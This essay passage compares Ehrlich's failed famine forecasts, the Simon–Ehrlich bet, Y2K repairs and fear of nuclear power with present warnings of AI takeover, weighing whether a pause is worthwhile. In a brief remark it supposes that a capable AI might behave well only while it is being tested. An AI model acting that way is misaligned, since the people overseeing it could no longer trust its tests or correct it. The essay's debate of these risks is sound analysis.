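Farmers now harvest more than 4 tonnes of grain per hectare on average, compared with well under 2 tonnes in 1968. According to *The Real Population Bomb*, an opinion piece from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, food production per person rose 26.5 percent in the forty years after Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* appeared. The United Nations still counted 925 million undernourished people in 2010, but their share of the population in developing countries had fallen by about half since Ehrlich wrote.

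Women had an average of about 5.3 children in 1963 and have about 2.2 now, as James (2026) reports in *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children*. The United Nations expects that around 2050 the figure will fall below the replacement rate, the level that keeps a population steady. Some governments now worry about having too few people. In *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*, Moss (2026) contrasts Ehrlich's warnings with the shrinking workforces of Japan, South Korea, China and Singapore.

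For a long time, however, Ehrlich was nearly right about the number of people. The population doubled from 3.5 billion to 7 billion in 43 years, not much longer than the 35 he expected. His main mistake was about how much food those people could grow and buy.

### Why the famines did not come

The American plant breeder Norman Borlaug had spent years in Mexico developing wheat with short, stiff stalks. Farmers could use far more fertilizer on this wheat because it didn't fall over, as tall wheat does, when its heads grew heavy. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, while its population grew by little more than a tenth. An American official named these gains the "green revolution" in March 1968, two months before Ehrlich's book came out.

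People disagree about who deserves the credit. A University of Pittsburgh lecture credits "just a handful of scientists," chiefly Borlaug. The blog post *History Doesn't Repeat, But It Rhymes* (Unmitigated Risk, 2025) credits the profit motive, because scarcity raised prices and high prices paid for more land, seed, fertilizer and ships. Both accounts are incomplete. Foundations and governments paid for Borlaug's research, and the Indian government imported thousands of tonnes of the new seed, but millions of farmers planted it because they could sell the grain.

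Birth rates fell in poor countries as they had in rich ones. Parents who moved to cities no longer needed children to work on a farm, and as more children survived, couples had fewer. Contraception also became easier to get, and Dorling thinks Ehrlich's book helped with that. Some of the decline may therefore have been a response to the warning.

Trade helped feed countries that could not grow enough for themselves. Ehrlich considered much of the industrial world overpopulated because it imported food, and he said its money would be "rather indigestible" once nobody had food to sell. But exporters always had food to sell. The famines that did occur had more to do with war, bad government and poverty than with a world food shortage. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, the year of its famine, than in the years just before and after. Floods had cost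 farm laborers their wages, so they could not afford rice.

Ehrlich and the environmental scientist John Holdren put part of this reasoning into an equation in 1971. They wrote *I = P × A × T*, where *I* is the damage people do to the environment, *P* is population, *A* is consumption per person and *T* is the damage done by each unit of consumption. If *A* and *T* stay the same, doubling *P* doubles the damage. Dorling objects that consumption per person is total consumption divided by population, or *C/P*, so population cancels out and leaves *I = C × T*. This rearrangement proves less than he suggests, because total consumption still depends partly on population. The more serious problem is that *A* and *T* do not stay the same. When something becomes scarce, people use less of it or find another way to do the same job. The equation treats the three quantities as separate, so it leaves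 out this adaptation, as the famine forecast did.

### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought that people usually adapt to scarcity. He argued that when a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to look for more of it, recycle it or replace it. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to pick any raw materials and any date more than a year away, and Simon bet that their inflation-adjusted prices would fall by then.

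Ehrlich and his colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal on September 29, 1980, for a total of $1,000. If the same quantities cost more ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay it. The world gained about 850 million people in the 1980s, more than in any earlier decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07. In *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*, Human Progress puts the average real decline at 36 percent, which is consistent with that payment. Prices in general had risen by nearly 60 percent, so the metals would have had to cost about $1,580 in 1990 to keep up with inflation, but they still cost about $1,000.

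Simon was also lucky with the decade of the bet. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) checked who would have won a bet on the same five metals in other periods since 1900. Ehrlich would have won most of the bets, and by a wide margin. In the published version of the study, Kiel and colleagues (2010) found that Simon would have won only 38.4 percent of the time. They also cite an earlier study in which he would have won in five decades out of ten. The margins favor Ehrlich partly because a price cannot fall by more than 100 percent but can rise by any amount.

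Metal prices also change for reasons that have nothing to do with population. In the 1980s an international cartel that had been holding up the price of tin collapsed. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* attributes the fall in copper's price to a new way of extracting it from ore. The new method fits Simon's theory well, but the cartel's collapse is weak evidence for or against either man's theory.

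The long record is worse for Ehrlich than the count of wins suggests. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data checked each metal decade by decade and found that the winner often changed. But Marketplace (2025) reports that prices moved little over the whole century, although the world economy grew enormously. If population growth were exhausting these metals, they should have become much more expensive. Simon originally claimed only that raw materials would not cost more in the long run, and he was roughly right about these five metals.

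Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on a second bet. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered to bet that 15 conditions would get worse, including the temperature, the area of tropical forest and the amount of cropland per person. Simon declined, saying it was like being asked to bet on the state of the running track when he wanted to bet on the athletes' times. He would have lost 11 of the 15. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, calls the results on these indicators mixed and adds that the measures of human welfare Simon preferred improved significantly. Simon and Ehrlich also disagreed about which measurements would show that humanity was in trouble, and a bet on the price of tin could not settle that.

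### Sterilization and birth limits

In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich called for population control in the United States "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail." The column *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) says he also wanted to pressure India into sterilizing men who had what he considered enough children, and wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments.

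Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in India in 1975, and her government sterilized more than 8 million people in a coercive campaign from 1976 to 1977. Officials sometimes refused ration cards to people who would not have the operation. China limited most urban couples to one child from around 1980 until 2015. Local officials enforced the policy with fines, forced sterilizations and forced abortions. China's birth rate had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade, so the policy probably caused much of this suffering for little further reduction in births.

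Ehrlich's part in this is less clear than many columns suggest. Dorling writes that the Ehrlichs' work "encouraged" both policies, and Bunk, a site that collects writing on American history, describes the book as triggering a worldwide wave of repression. Historical studies spread the responsibility more widely. India adopted a national family planning program in 1952, when Ehrlich was a student. In *Fatal Misconception* (2008), the historian Matthew Connelly describes an international movement of foundations, aid agencies and governments that pushed for population control long before Ehrlich was famous, but also shows that Indian politicians ran the campaign of 1976. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces China's one-child rule largely to a group of missile scientists led by Song Jian, who borrowed their methods from European researchers influenced by *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report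 on the exhaustion of resources.

Alarm about population therefore helped cause these abuses, and Ehrlich spread the alarm, but neither government needed his book to act. The Big Think (2023) version of the Pessimists Archive column quotes the closest parallel in the AI debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that governments should be willing to destroy unauthorized data centers by airstrike. A temporary pause in training would have drawbacks too, but it would not involve operating on people against their will. The Indian campaign is a good reason to examine what a frightened government would do with new powers over AI.

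### Naming a date

Ehrlich died on March 13, 2026, at 93, and the obituaries reopened the argument over whether he had ever admitted his mistakes. Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* (2026) reports his critics' complaint that he never did. The complaint is a little unfair, because in *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009), he and his wife Anne conceded that the original book's scenarios were "way off, especially in their timing" and that they had underestimated the world's resilience. But they also argued that the book's basic message had become more important than ever.

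His admirers tend to defend the message in the same way. Population Connection (2026), which he helped found, marked his death with his remark that humanity had financed the population problem "with a credit card issued by the atmosphere." A forecaster who predicts famine by 1985 and later points to the climate has changed the prediction, even though climate change is a serious problem and fertilizer and farm machinery contribute to it. In November the journal PNAS published a tribute that put "failed predictions" in quotation marks, which prompted Demsas's column. She does credit him with making predictions specific enough to be wrong. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, is more sympathetic and stresses Ehrlich's belief that scientists have a duty to speak out, which many of the researchers who now warn about AI share.

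The Big Think column bases its demand for a date on a question from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich. Brand asked how many years the world has to go without ending before a forecaster admits that the reason for predicting its end was wrong. It is reasonable to ask someone who is nearly certain for a date. Ehrlich in effect gave one when he wrote that the next nine years would probably tell the story, but he did not give up his thesis after they had passed. A deadline is useful only if either the forecaster or everyone else intends to hold the forecast to it.

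When a forecast gives only a probability, a date passing without the predicted event is a much weaker test. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 10 percent, another puts it at 0.1 percent, and an observer thinks they are equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe happens, the observer should favor the second person, but only by about 53 to 47, because both thought that result was likely. Paul Christiano's 50 percent estimate is easier to test. After three years of full-speed development without a takeover, the observer would be about 67 percent in favor of a skeptic who had expected none.

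It would be more useful to ask forecasters what they expect to see before the disaster. Ehrlich's forecast implied that food per person would fall through the 1970s. It rose instead, so anyone watching it could have started to doubt him long before 1985. People who fear AI could say what they would expect to find in the next few generations of models if training is producing unintended goals, and what finding would make them lower their estimates of the risk. Skeptics should say what finding would make them raise theirs, since a writer who would dismiss the warnings whatever the models did has not made a testable forecast either.

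### How far the comparison with AI holds

Overpopulation forecasts and AI warnings are most alike in how they use trends. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes an even more exact forecast than Ehrlich's. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to past population figures, and the formula reached infinity on that date. It matched the past well and stayed fairly close to the real population for about forty years. For 2020, however, it gives about 27 billion people, when the real number was 7.8 billion, and November 13, 2026 passed without incident. People who expect superintelligence within a few years also extend a curve beyond the data, and a good fit so far does not guarantee that the curve will continue.

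But AI forecasters could repeat Ehrlich's error. Population mostly kept growing as he expected, and he went wrong by assuming that people would not adapt. A forecaster could likewise predict correctly how capable AI models will become but ignore how developers, customers and governments will respond. Arguments that capable systems with bad goals will take control unless people prevent it are most like Ehrlich's when they include little about what people will do to prevent it.

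The comparison of experts favors the skeptics less than it first appears. Ehrlich studied butterflies, and plant breeders, some of whom were already harvesting the new wheat, were best placed to judge his forecast. Geoffrey Hinton and Christiano, by contrast, work on the technology they warn about. Skeptics can answer that some farming experts made the same mistake as Ehrlich. The agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, who published *Famine 1975!* a year before Ehrlich's book, thought India was beyond saving. Still, most AI researchers who give warnings express more doubt than Paddock or Ehrlich did. Yudkowsky is the exception, so the comparison fits him best.

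The largest difference is that famine develops over months and years and gives warning. India's monsoon rains failed in 1965 and again in 1966. Grain prices rose, the United States shipped millions of tonnes of wheat, and within three years Indian farmers were harvesting record crops from the new seed. If the seed had done poorly, farmers could have tried another variety the next season. Even a terrible famine in one country would have left other countries able to send food and learn from the failure. An AI takeover, as Christiano describes it, would leave nobody able to try again. It might also happen in less than the three years India needed to recover.

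Prices may also do less to prevent an AI catastrophe than to prevent famine. When grain is scarce, hungry people will pay more for it, which gives farmers a reason to grow more. Nobody pays a company directly for making human extinction less likely, because the benefit goes to everyone, including people who buy from its competitors. Customers do pay for systems that follow instructions and do not break into other people's computers, so developers can profit from fixing the failures that customers notice. They have much less financial incentive to fix a flaw that causes no trouble until the system is powerful.

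Skeptics can reply, as they do when they compare AI to electricity, that AI may also advance gradually enough for people to correct it. Companies release models one after another, so developers can study each model's failures before the next one arrives. The Unmitigated Risk post admits that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies but argues that markets also adapt faster when more is at stake. Late adaptation can still do some good in the post's examples, programming jobs and computer chip sales, but it can't prevent a takeover that has already happened. With wheat, farmers could check each year whether their fixes were working by weighing the harvest. For AI, the skeptics' reply works only if early failures resemble the dangerous ones closely enough that fixing the early ones also prevents the later ones.

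## Y2K and the difference between a false alarm and a prevented disaster

The famines Ehrlich predicted did not happen, partly because farmers and governments adapted in ways he had not expected. The people who warned about the year-2000 computer bug were asking for adaptation, saying that computers would fail on January 1, 2000 unless somebody repaired them. Organizations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. The Critic's feature treats this as a false alarm, while George Pitcher, who worked on the problem, treats it as a disaster that was prevented because people acted on the warning.

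### The fault and the repair

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s usually stored a year as two digits, so 1965 became 65. Computer memory was expensive, and few of them expected their programs to last until 2000. To find someone's age, a program subtracted the year of birth from the current year. In 1999, this gave the correct age for a person born in 1965, 99 − 65 = 34. In 2000, it gave 00 − 65 = −65. Depending on the rest of the program, the computer might stop, reject the record, or drop the minus sign and treat a 35-year-old as 65.

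The error could appear before 2000 if a calculation crossed a century. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by the engineer who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work, gives the example of Mary Bandar of Winona, in the United States. In 1992, at age 104, she was invited to join a class of four-year-olds, because 92 − 88 = 4.

Programmers could repair a program by expanding every year to four digits. This fixed the problem permanently, but they had to change the program, its stored data and every connected system together. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two digits and added a rule, such as reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The calculation then became 2000 − 1965 = 35. Windowing works only until the dates pass the end of the window.

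Both methods were easy to understand but tedious to apply. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Thomas once asked 60 IT directors from one large British group about their most important systems, and none was confident they could rebuild them without introducing errors.

Much of this work happened because of the warnings. In a May 1995 British survey, 70 percent of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, but only 15 percent of senior managers were, and only 8 percent of organizations had done a full audit. By 1997 most accounting firms had told their clients to prove that their critical systems would keep working. The United Nations invited officials from about 120 countries to a meeting in December 1998. John Koskinen, who ran the American government's effort, recalled that probably half of them "weren't sure why they were there." By the next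 meeting, six months later, nearly all the countries had a serious program.

Nobody knows exactly what the repairs cost. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a Commerce Department study, put American spending at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, also gives higher estimates from two research companies: $134 billion from International Data Corporation and $150 billion to $225 billion from the Gartner Group. International Data Corporation estimated worldwide spending at $320 billion, and a Newsweek journalist estimated it at $500 billion. Thomas gives a similar range but admits that the evidence for it is poor.

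### What failed anyway

Hundreds of failures became public after January 1, and most were minor. A video store in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting one film for 100 years. Payroll software at the German Opera in Berlin treated a child born in 1995 as a 95-year-old and withheld a family subsidy from the parents. Repairs caused some of the trouble. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, which Thomas blames on a botched fix.

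A much more serious failure occurred in Sheffield, England, where a hospital laboratory used blood tests and age to estimate each pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. From January 2000 the software got the women's ages wrong and classed some high-risk women as low-risk, so doctors did not offer them further tests. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reported 150 wrong results, four births of babies with the syndrome and two late abortions. *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, a thesis by Chozos based on the official inquiry, gives 158 women, two births and two late abortions.

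A nurse at another hospital noticed within about two weeks that the laboratory was reporting too few high-risk pregnancies, and she called several times. The laboratory's staff had tested the program for Y2K and trusted the result. When they finally examined the software in May, they found and fixed the fault in 37 minutes.

### Why a quiet January proves little

In *The last word on Y2K*, Arthur (2000) tells a parable about the German town of Hamelin. Shortly before the year 1000, a rumor spread that the new age would bring rats to the public buildings, so the town hired rat preventers. The century turned and nobody saw a rat. The embarrassed city fathers summoned the preventers to complain that they had spent a great deal of money on rats that did not exist.

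Y2K may have been a false alarm, but the quiet January of 2000 was little evidence that it was. Suppose that in 1999 an observer thought Y2K was equally likely to be a false alarm or a real danger. If it was a false alarm, the chance of a quiet January was perhaps 99 percent. If it was a real danger and people had repaired the important systems, the chance was perhaps 90 percent. After a quiet January, the observer should put the probability of a false alarm at 99/(99 + 90), or about 52 percent, barely higher than the original 50 percent.

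A quiet January in a country that had repaired nothing would be much better evidence. If the danger was real, that country might have only a 20 percent chance of a quiet January. A quiet January there would raise the probability of a false alarm to 99/(99 + 20), or about 83 percent.

### Countries and firms that spent little

The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks such evidence exists. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) relies mainly on Italy, whose official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. The body's head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was, and engineers repaired only the most critical systems. A British task force advised travelers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year, and the United States and Australia planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some unprepared countries. But Italy had only minor problems, as did the many small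 businesses and schools that had done little to prepare.

Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He thinks most organizations should have "fixed on failure," repairing programs only after they went wrong. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* makes a similar comparison with Russia, China and small African nations. The African examples are weaker evidence than Italy, because a computer bug can do little damage in a country with few computers. Quiggin accepts this explanation for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere.

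Quiggin also argues that 1999 should have reassured people. Many organizations began their 2000 fiscal year during 1999, so their programs were already handling the new dates. Gartner expected about 35 percent of failures to come that year, which implied roughly twice as many in 2000. No critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero. That was too confident, because some systems may have survived 1999 only because people had repaired them. In December 1999, faulty card terminals also rejected valid cards across Britain, and retailers said they lost $5 million in sales.

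Defenders of the repairs reply that Italy did spend money. According to figures Thomas cites, Italians spent $97 per telephone line on Y2K in 1999, and Americans spent $195. Telephone lines are a rough substitute for the number of computers, which nobody had counted. These figures understate the difference between the two countries, because Americans had already spent heavily for years. If Americans spent $100 billion in total, that was about $580 per line. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the work among governments, also says the real differences between countries were smaller than they appeared. But its own index runs from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, so some countries almost certainly did much less than others.

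A better reply is that the low spenders benefited from other people's work, so their escape is poor evidence that the bug was harmless. When a supplier corrected a program for its big customers, small firms and Italian offices could use the corrected version too. Programmers also built tools that found and fixed two-digit years automatically, and the cost of a repair fell from $1 or $2 per line of code in 1996 to a few cents. Engineers who had already tested power plants and telephone systems could tell latecomers which few devices needed attention.

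This help weakens the comparison between countries. Suppose that, if the danger was real, the help raised an unprepared country's chance of a quiet January from 20 to 70 percent. A quiet January there would then raise the probability that Y2K was a false alarm to only about 59 percent.

Quiggin answers that countries could not have relied on repairs made elsewhere if safety depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices, as many consultants claimed. He is right about devices, but one correction to a software product can protect everyone who uses it. He also asks why Australia did not wait and use other countries' corrections, as Italy had. Perhaps it should have, but not every country could wait, because somebody had to pay for the first corrections.

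The failures are also hard to count, because organizations gain nothing by publicizing them. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, even though reliable news services had described problems in many of them. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, as saying that many people abroad "were simply embarrassed." People might hide a broken payroll program out of embarrassment, but they could not hide a national blackout, so Italy's quiet January is still strong evidence against the predictions of general collapse.

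The evidence from small firms also mostly supports Quiggin. According to the Senate committee's list of failures, about 5 percent of private British firms had computer trouble in surveys, as did more than 15 percent of small French businesses. These firms generally fixed the problem and carried on. But fixing on failure works only if somebody notices the failure, and in Sheffield that took almost five months.

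### What engineers found when they moved the clocks forward

Engineers could test for Y2K failures directly by setting a computer's clock to the last minutes of 1999 and watching what happened at midnight. Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor. Britain's Ministry of Defence admitted that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would have failed to respond to an attack.

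These tests proved the faults were real, but not that they would have caused a disaster. Chrysler could have opened the doors by hand, and a reactor that shuts down is usually safe. But a country that lost several reactors on the same winter night could have had a serious power shortage. Y2K was unusual because so many systems could fail at once, when the people who could repair them would all be busy.

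Testing also showed that one of the largest fears was mistaken. Predictions about falling planes and failing power grids depended largely on embedded chips, the small processors inside other machines. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, test results put the rate at 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. Quiggin points out that if a machine needed the correct date to run, it would have stopped whenever someone changed its battery, so engineers had good reason not to build one.

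The Senate committee knew about the chip results when it wrote its final report but still called the spending necessary, based on what experts had told it in 1998 and early 1999. This defends the decision to spend the money but does not show that all the repairs were needed. A doctor can likewise be right to order a scan that finds nothing. The committee was also judging a campaign that it had helped to lead. Thomas had worked for a company that sold repairs, and Quiggin had said publicly in 1999 that the bug might never cause problems, so they were defending their earlier positions too.

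### Which systems needed the repairs

Y2K was a prevented disaster for large systems that constantly calculate with dates, such as payrolls, pensions and card payments. Engineers found thousands of faults in them. Without repairs, many organizations would have struggled to pay people or send correct bills, all within the same few weeks. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years later, Quiggin accepts that the repairs succeeded in big organizations with critical systems of this kind. A software engineer who had worked on medical laboratory systems replied that Y2K work uncovered faults that would have affected companies testing millions of patients.

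The warning was largely a false alarm for embedded chips, office microwave ovens and most small firms' computers. The predictions of general collapse were probably false alarms too. Shortly after January 1, 2000, Koskinen said that the world as people knew it would have ended if nobody had done any more work after early 1998. The quiet January doesn't refute his claim, because people did the work, but the chip results make it hard to believe. Official forecasts had become much milder by November 1999, when Brown and Campbell expected Y2K to have no more than a "transient effect" on American economic growth, which was about right.

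No one yet knows how much of the money was necessary. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but its only official review was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. Quiggin now thinks people will never settle the question.

### What would the repair for AI be?

Y2K supports doing nothing about AI only if it was a false alarm, because a prevented disaster would be a reason to act on warnings. The evidence supports calling it a false alarm for only some systems. Even Quiggin wanted vigorous repairs to critical systems, with the rest fixed when they failed. By the same reasoning, if an AI takeover is a credible danger, people should prepare for it in advance, because nobody could fix it afterward.

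Skeptics can answer that an AI takeover is more like the embedded chips than the payrolls, a frightening possibility that careful testing would show to be unlikely. They may be right, but engineers stopped worrying about the chips because they had tested them, and a list of earlier false alarms could not have replaced those tests.

A writer who cites Y2K as a success has to explain what the matching repair for AI would be. In the 1990s, engineers knew what caused the fault, when most of the trouble would start and how a repaired program should behave. In January 1997 the British standards body published four rules for handling dates. One was that no value for the current date should interrupt a program, which engineers could test. AI developers can correct bad behavior they have seen, monitor their systems or pause training, but none of these is an agreed way to ensure that a system far more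 capable than people pursues the goals its makers intended. Developers also have no equivalent of setting a computer's clock forward to test a repair, because they cannot test a system that does not exist yet, and a capable system might behave well only while someone is testing it.

Pitcher expects regulated markets to keep AI safe, as he thinks they did with Y2K. In 1999 regulators and auditors could ask whether a company would finish a known repair by a fixed date. The Cooperation Center credits this immovable deadline with making every country take the threat seriously. People who warn about AI disagree by years about when the danger will arrive, so a government or company can always decide to wait longer.

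Companies also had strong reasons of their own to prepare for Y2K. Quiggin thinks these reasons were too strong, because a manager who recommended waiting would get little credit if nothing happened and might face a lawsuit if something did. AI developers face almost the opposite pressure, because a company that slows down to work on safety may lose customers to its rivals. So even if managers overreacted to Y2K, that is little reason to expect AI companies to overreact to warnings about their own products.

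## Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and what survival proves

If John Quiggin is right about Y2K, organizations wasted money on a danger they had overestimated. Defenders of nuclear power make the more serious charge that fear of reactors killed people. Lists of past technology fears often put reactors and nuclear weapons together, but a reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its fuel contains too little of the kind of uranium that splits easily. People feared accidents and radiation from reactors, but they feared that nuclear weapons would end civilization. The Daily Beast's column uses nuclear power to argue that caution can do harm, while Miron uses the weapons to argue that a prediction of doom failed.

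### The price of fearing reactors

Coal plants produce far more of the world's electricity than reactors do, so comparing total deaths would exaggerate the danger of coal relative to nuclear power. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* instead compares deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, which is roughly the electricity that 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

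| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure is based on an assumed 433 deaths from the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and 2,314 from the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, in Japan. Reactors produced 96,876 terawatt-hours between 1965 and 2021, so the 2,747 deaths come to 0.028 per terawatt-hour. Researchers disagree about Chernobyl's death toll, and some expect as many as 60,000 eventual cancer deaths. That toll would raise the rate to about 0.64, a fortieth of the rate for coal. Most of the Fukushima deaths came from the strain of the evacuation. Radiation may have killed one person there, according to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*.

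The coal figure is probably too low. It comes from a 2007 study of European power plants, which have strict emission controls, and later research has found that air pollution does more harm than people thought. Our World in Data suggests the true global rate could be four to nine times higher.

Hydropower's death rate comes almost entirely from one event, the failure of China's Banqiao Dam in 1975, which killed about 171,000 people. Without it, hydropower would look as safe as wind. A technology can therefore have an excellent safety record until a rare disaster kills more people than all its earlier accidents combined. Supporters of strict rules can also argue that reactors are safe partly because people feared them.

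A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. A coal plant producing the same amount would kill about 200 people a year at the European rate, and in fourteen years it would kill more people than Our World in Data attributes to Chernobyl and Fukushima together. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* estimates that nuclear reactors had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution.

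#### Did fear stop the building?

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody was hurt, but Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident turned the public against nuclear energy and halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. The country had aimed for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power would have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths.

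Other writers blame Chernobyl. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) discusses a paper by Makarin, Qian and Wang and concludes that the disaster ended nuclear plant construction in the United States. The newsletter post *Chernobyl killed 4 million people* reports the paper's estimate that people worldwide lost 318 million years of life to the extra air pollution between 1986 and 2020. The post's title divides those years by 80, which assumes that each victim lost a whole lifetime. A study that Reason cites implies a loss of about 29 years per death, which would raise the total to about 11 million deaths. The paper acknowledges large uncertainty, and the number of deaths is even less certain than the number of years.

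All these estimates depend on how many reactors companies would have built if people had been less afraid. Jonathan Koomey and Nate Hultman think the Three Mile Island accident mattered less than most people believe. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011), they point out that about 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations came before 1979. Companies placed their last order for a new reactor in 1978, and they later canceled every reactor ordered after 1973.

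Koomey and Hultman give more weight to economics. Electricity demand grew by about 7 percent a year until the 1973 oil crisis, then by around 3 percent. Power companies aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35 percent more. Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980, which is ruinous for a project that earns nothing during years of construction. Builders also started some reactors with only a tenth of the design finished. France, Germany and Britain had rising costs and delays too, without an accident like Three Mile Island.

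This is good evidence that the accident was not the main cause, but it doesn't rule out fear in general. The anti-nuclear movement began well before 1979, and safety rules can raise costs before any accident happens. In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) studied seven countries with more than half of all the reactors ever built. He found that the disruption began in the late 1960s and 1970s and that the lost benefits were substantial. Koomey and Hultman accept that rules adopted after the accident raised costs and that some may have gone too far, but they think some tightening was justified. In *Three Mile Island*, Hultman and Koomey (2013) also say that safety concerns are undoubtedly one reason the public is averse to new reactors.

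Fear of nuclear power probably caused many deaths, because coal plants supplied electricity that reactors could have produced. But nobody has separated its effect from that of weak demand and expensive loans. The figure of 2.3 million is an estimate of the deaths that many more reactors could have prevented, and fear accounts for only part of it.

### When caution pays

Nuclear power shows why people who urge caution need to consider what it costs. A simple rule compares that cost with the harm that caution might prevent. Let *L* be the loss if the disaster happens, *p* the probability that it happens without precautions, and *C* the cost of precautions that would prevent it. Doing nothing has an expected loss of *p × L*, while precautions cost *C* whether or not the danger was real. Precautions are therefore worthwhile when *p × L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C/L*.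 For example, a $30 smoke alarm that would save a $300,000 house from burning down is worth buying if the chance of such a fire is above 1 in 10,000.

The rule counts against the caution about reactors. Suppose that caution caused 2.3 million deaths and that a very bad accident would kill 60,000 people. Then *C/L* is about 38, far above the maximum probability of 1, and the caution would have had to prevent more than 38 such accidents to be worthwhile. Even if fear caused only a twentieth of those deaths, the caution would have had to prevent about two accidents. Some individual safety measures surely cost little and saved lives, so the rule works better for judging each measure than for judging caution as a whole.

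The result for AI could be very different because the possible loss is so much larger. Critics of a pause in AI development say it would delay new medicines. Suppose a one-year pause caused a million deaths in this way but prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise kill all 8 billion people alive. The pause would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe was above 1 in 8,000. If the pause removed only a tenth of the danger, the chance would have to be above 1 in 800. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is far above both thresholds. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, or that a pause would not reduce the danger, should oppose the pause.

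Caution about AI may itself carry a risk of extinction, since a powerful AI might help people survive some other disaster. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave about a 2 percent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and thought it at least about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. If both estimates are right, stopping AI would remove one danger but leave people exposed to another. Aaronson favored going ahead "with extreme caution."

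Aaronson also named a threshold of his own, his "Faust parameter," which is the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said it might be as high as 0.02. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, which happened to be a similar number.

#### The trouble with an enormous loss

The rule gives absurd results if *L* is large enough. Some philosophers count everyone who might ever live among the losses from extinction. If that is 10 quadrillion people, a pause that causes a million deaths is worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe is above one in 10 billion. Nobody can tell whether a danger is that likely. Anyone with a frightening story could then demand almost any sacrifice, and an opponent could answer with an equally unlikely story in which the sacrifice causes extinction.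 Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises an astronomical reward to a victim who hands over his wallet.

Part of the answer is that *L* may be much smaller than such calculations assume. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that these calculations often ignore background risk, the chance that something else destroys humanity later. If that chance is 20 percent in every century, humanity will last only about five more centuries on average, even if AI does no harm. With 10 billion births a century, the loss would be about 50 billion future people, not 10 quadrillion. Thorstad also objects to treating a lower risk in one period as a lower risk for all time. A pause that makes this decade safer, for example, doesn't protect people a million years from now.

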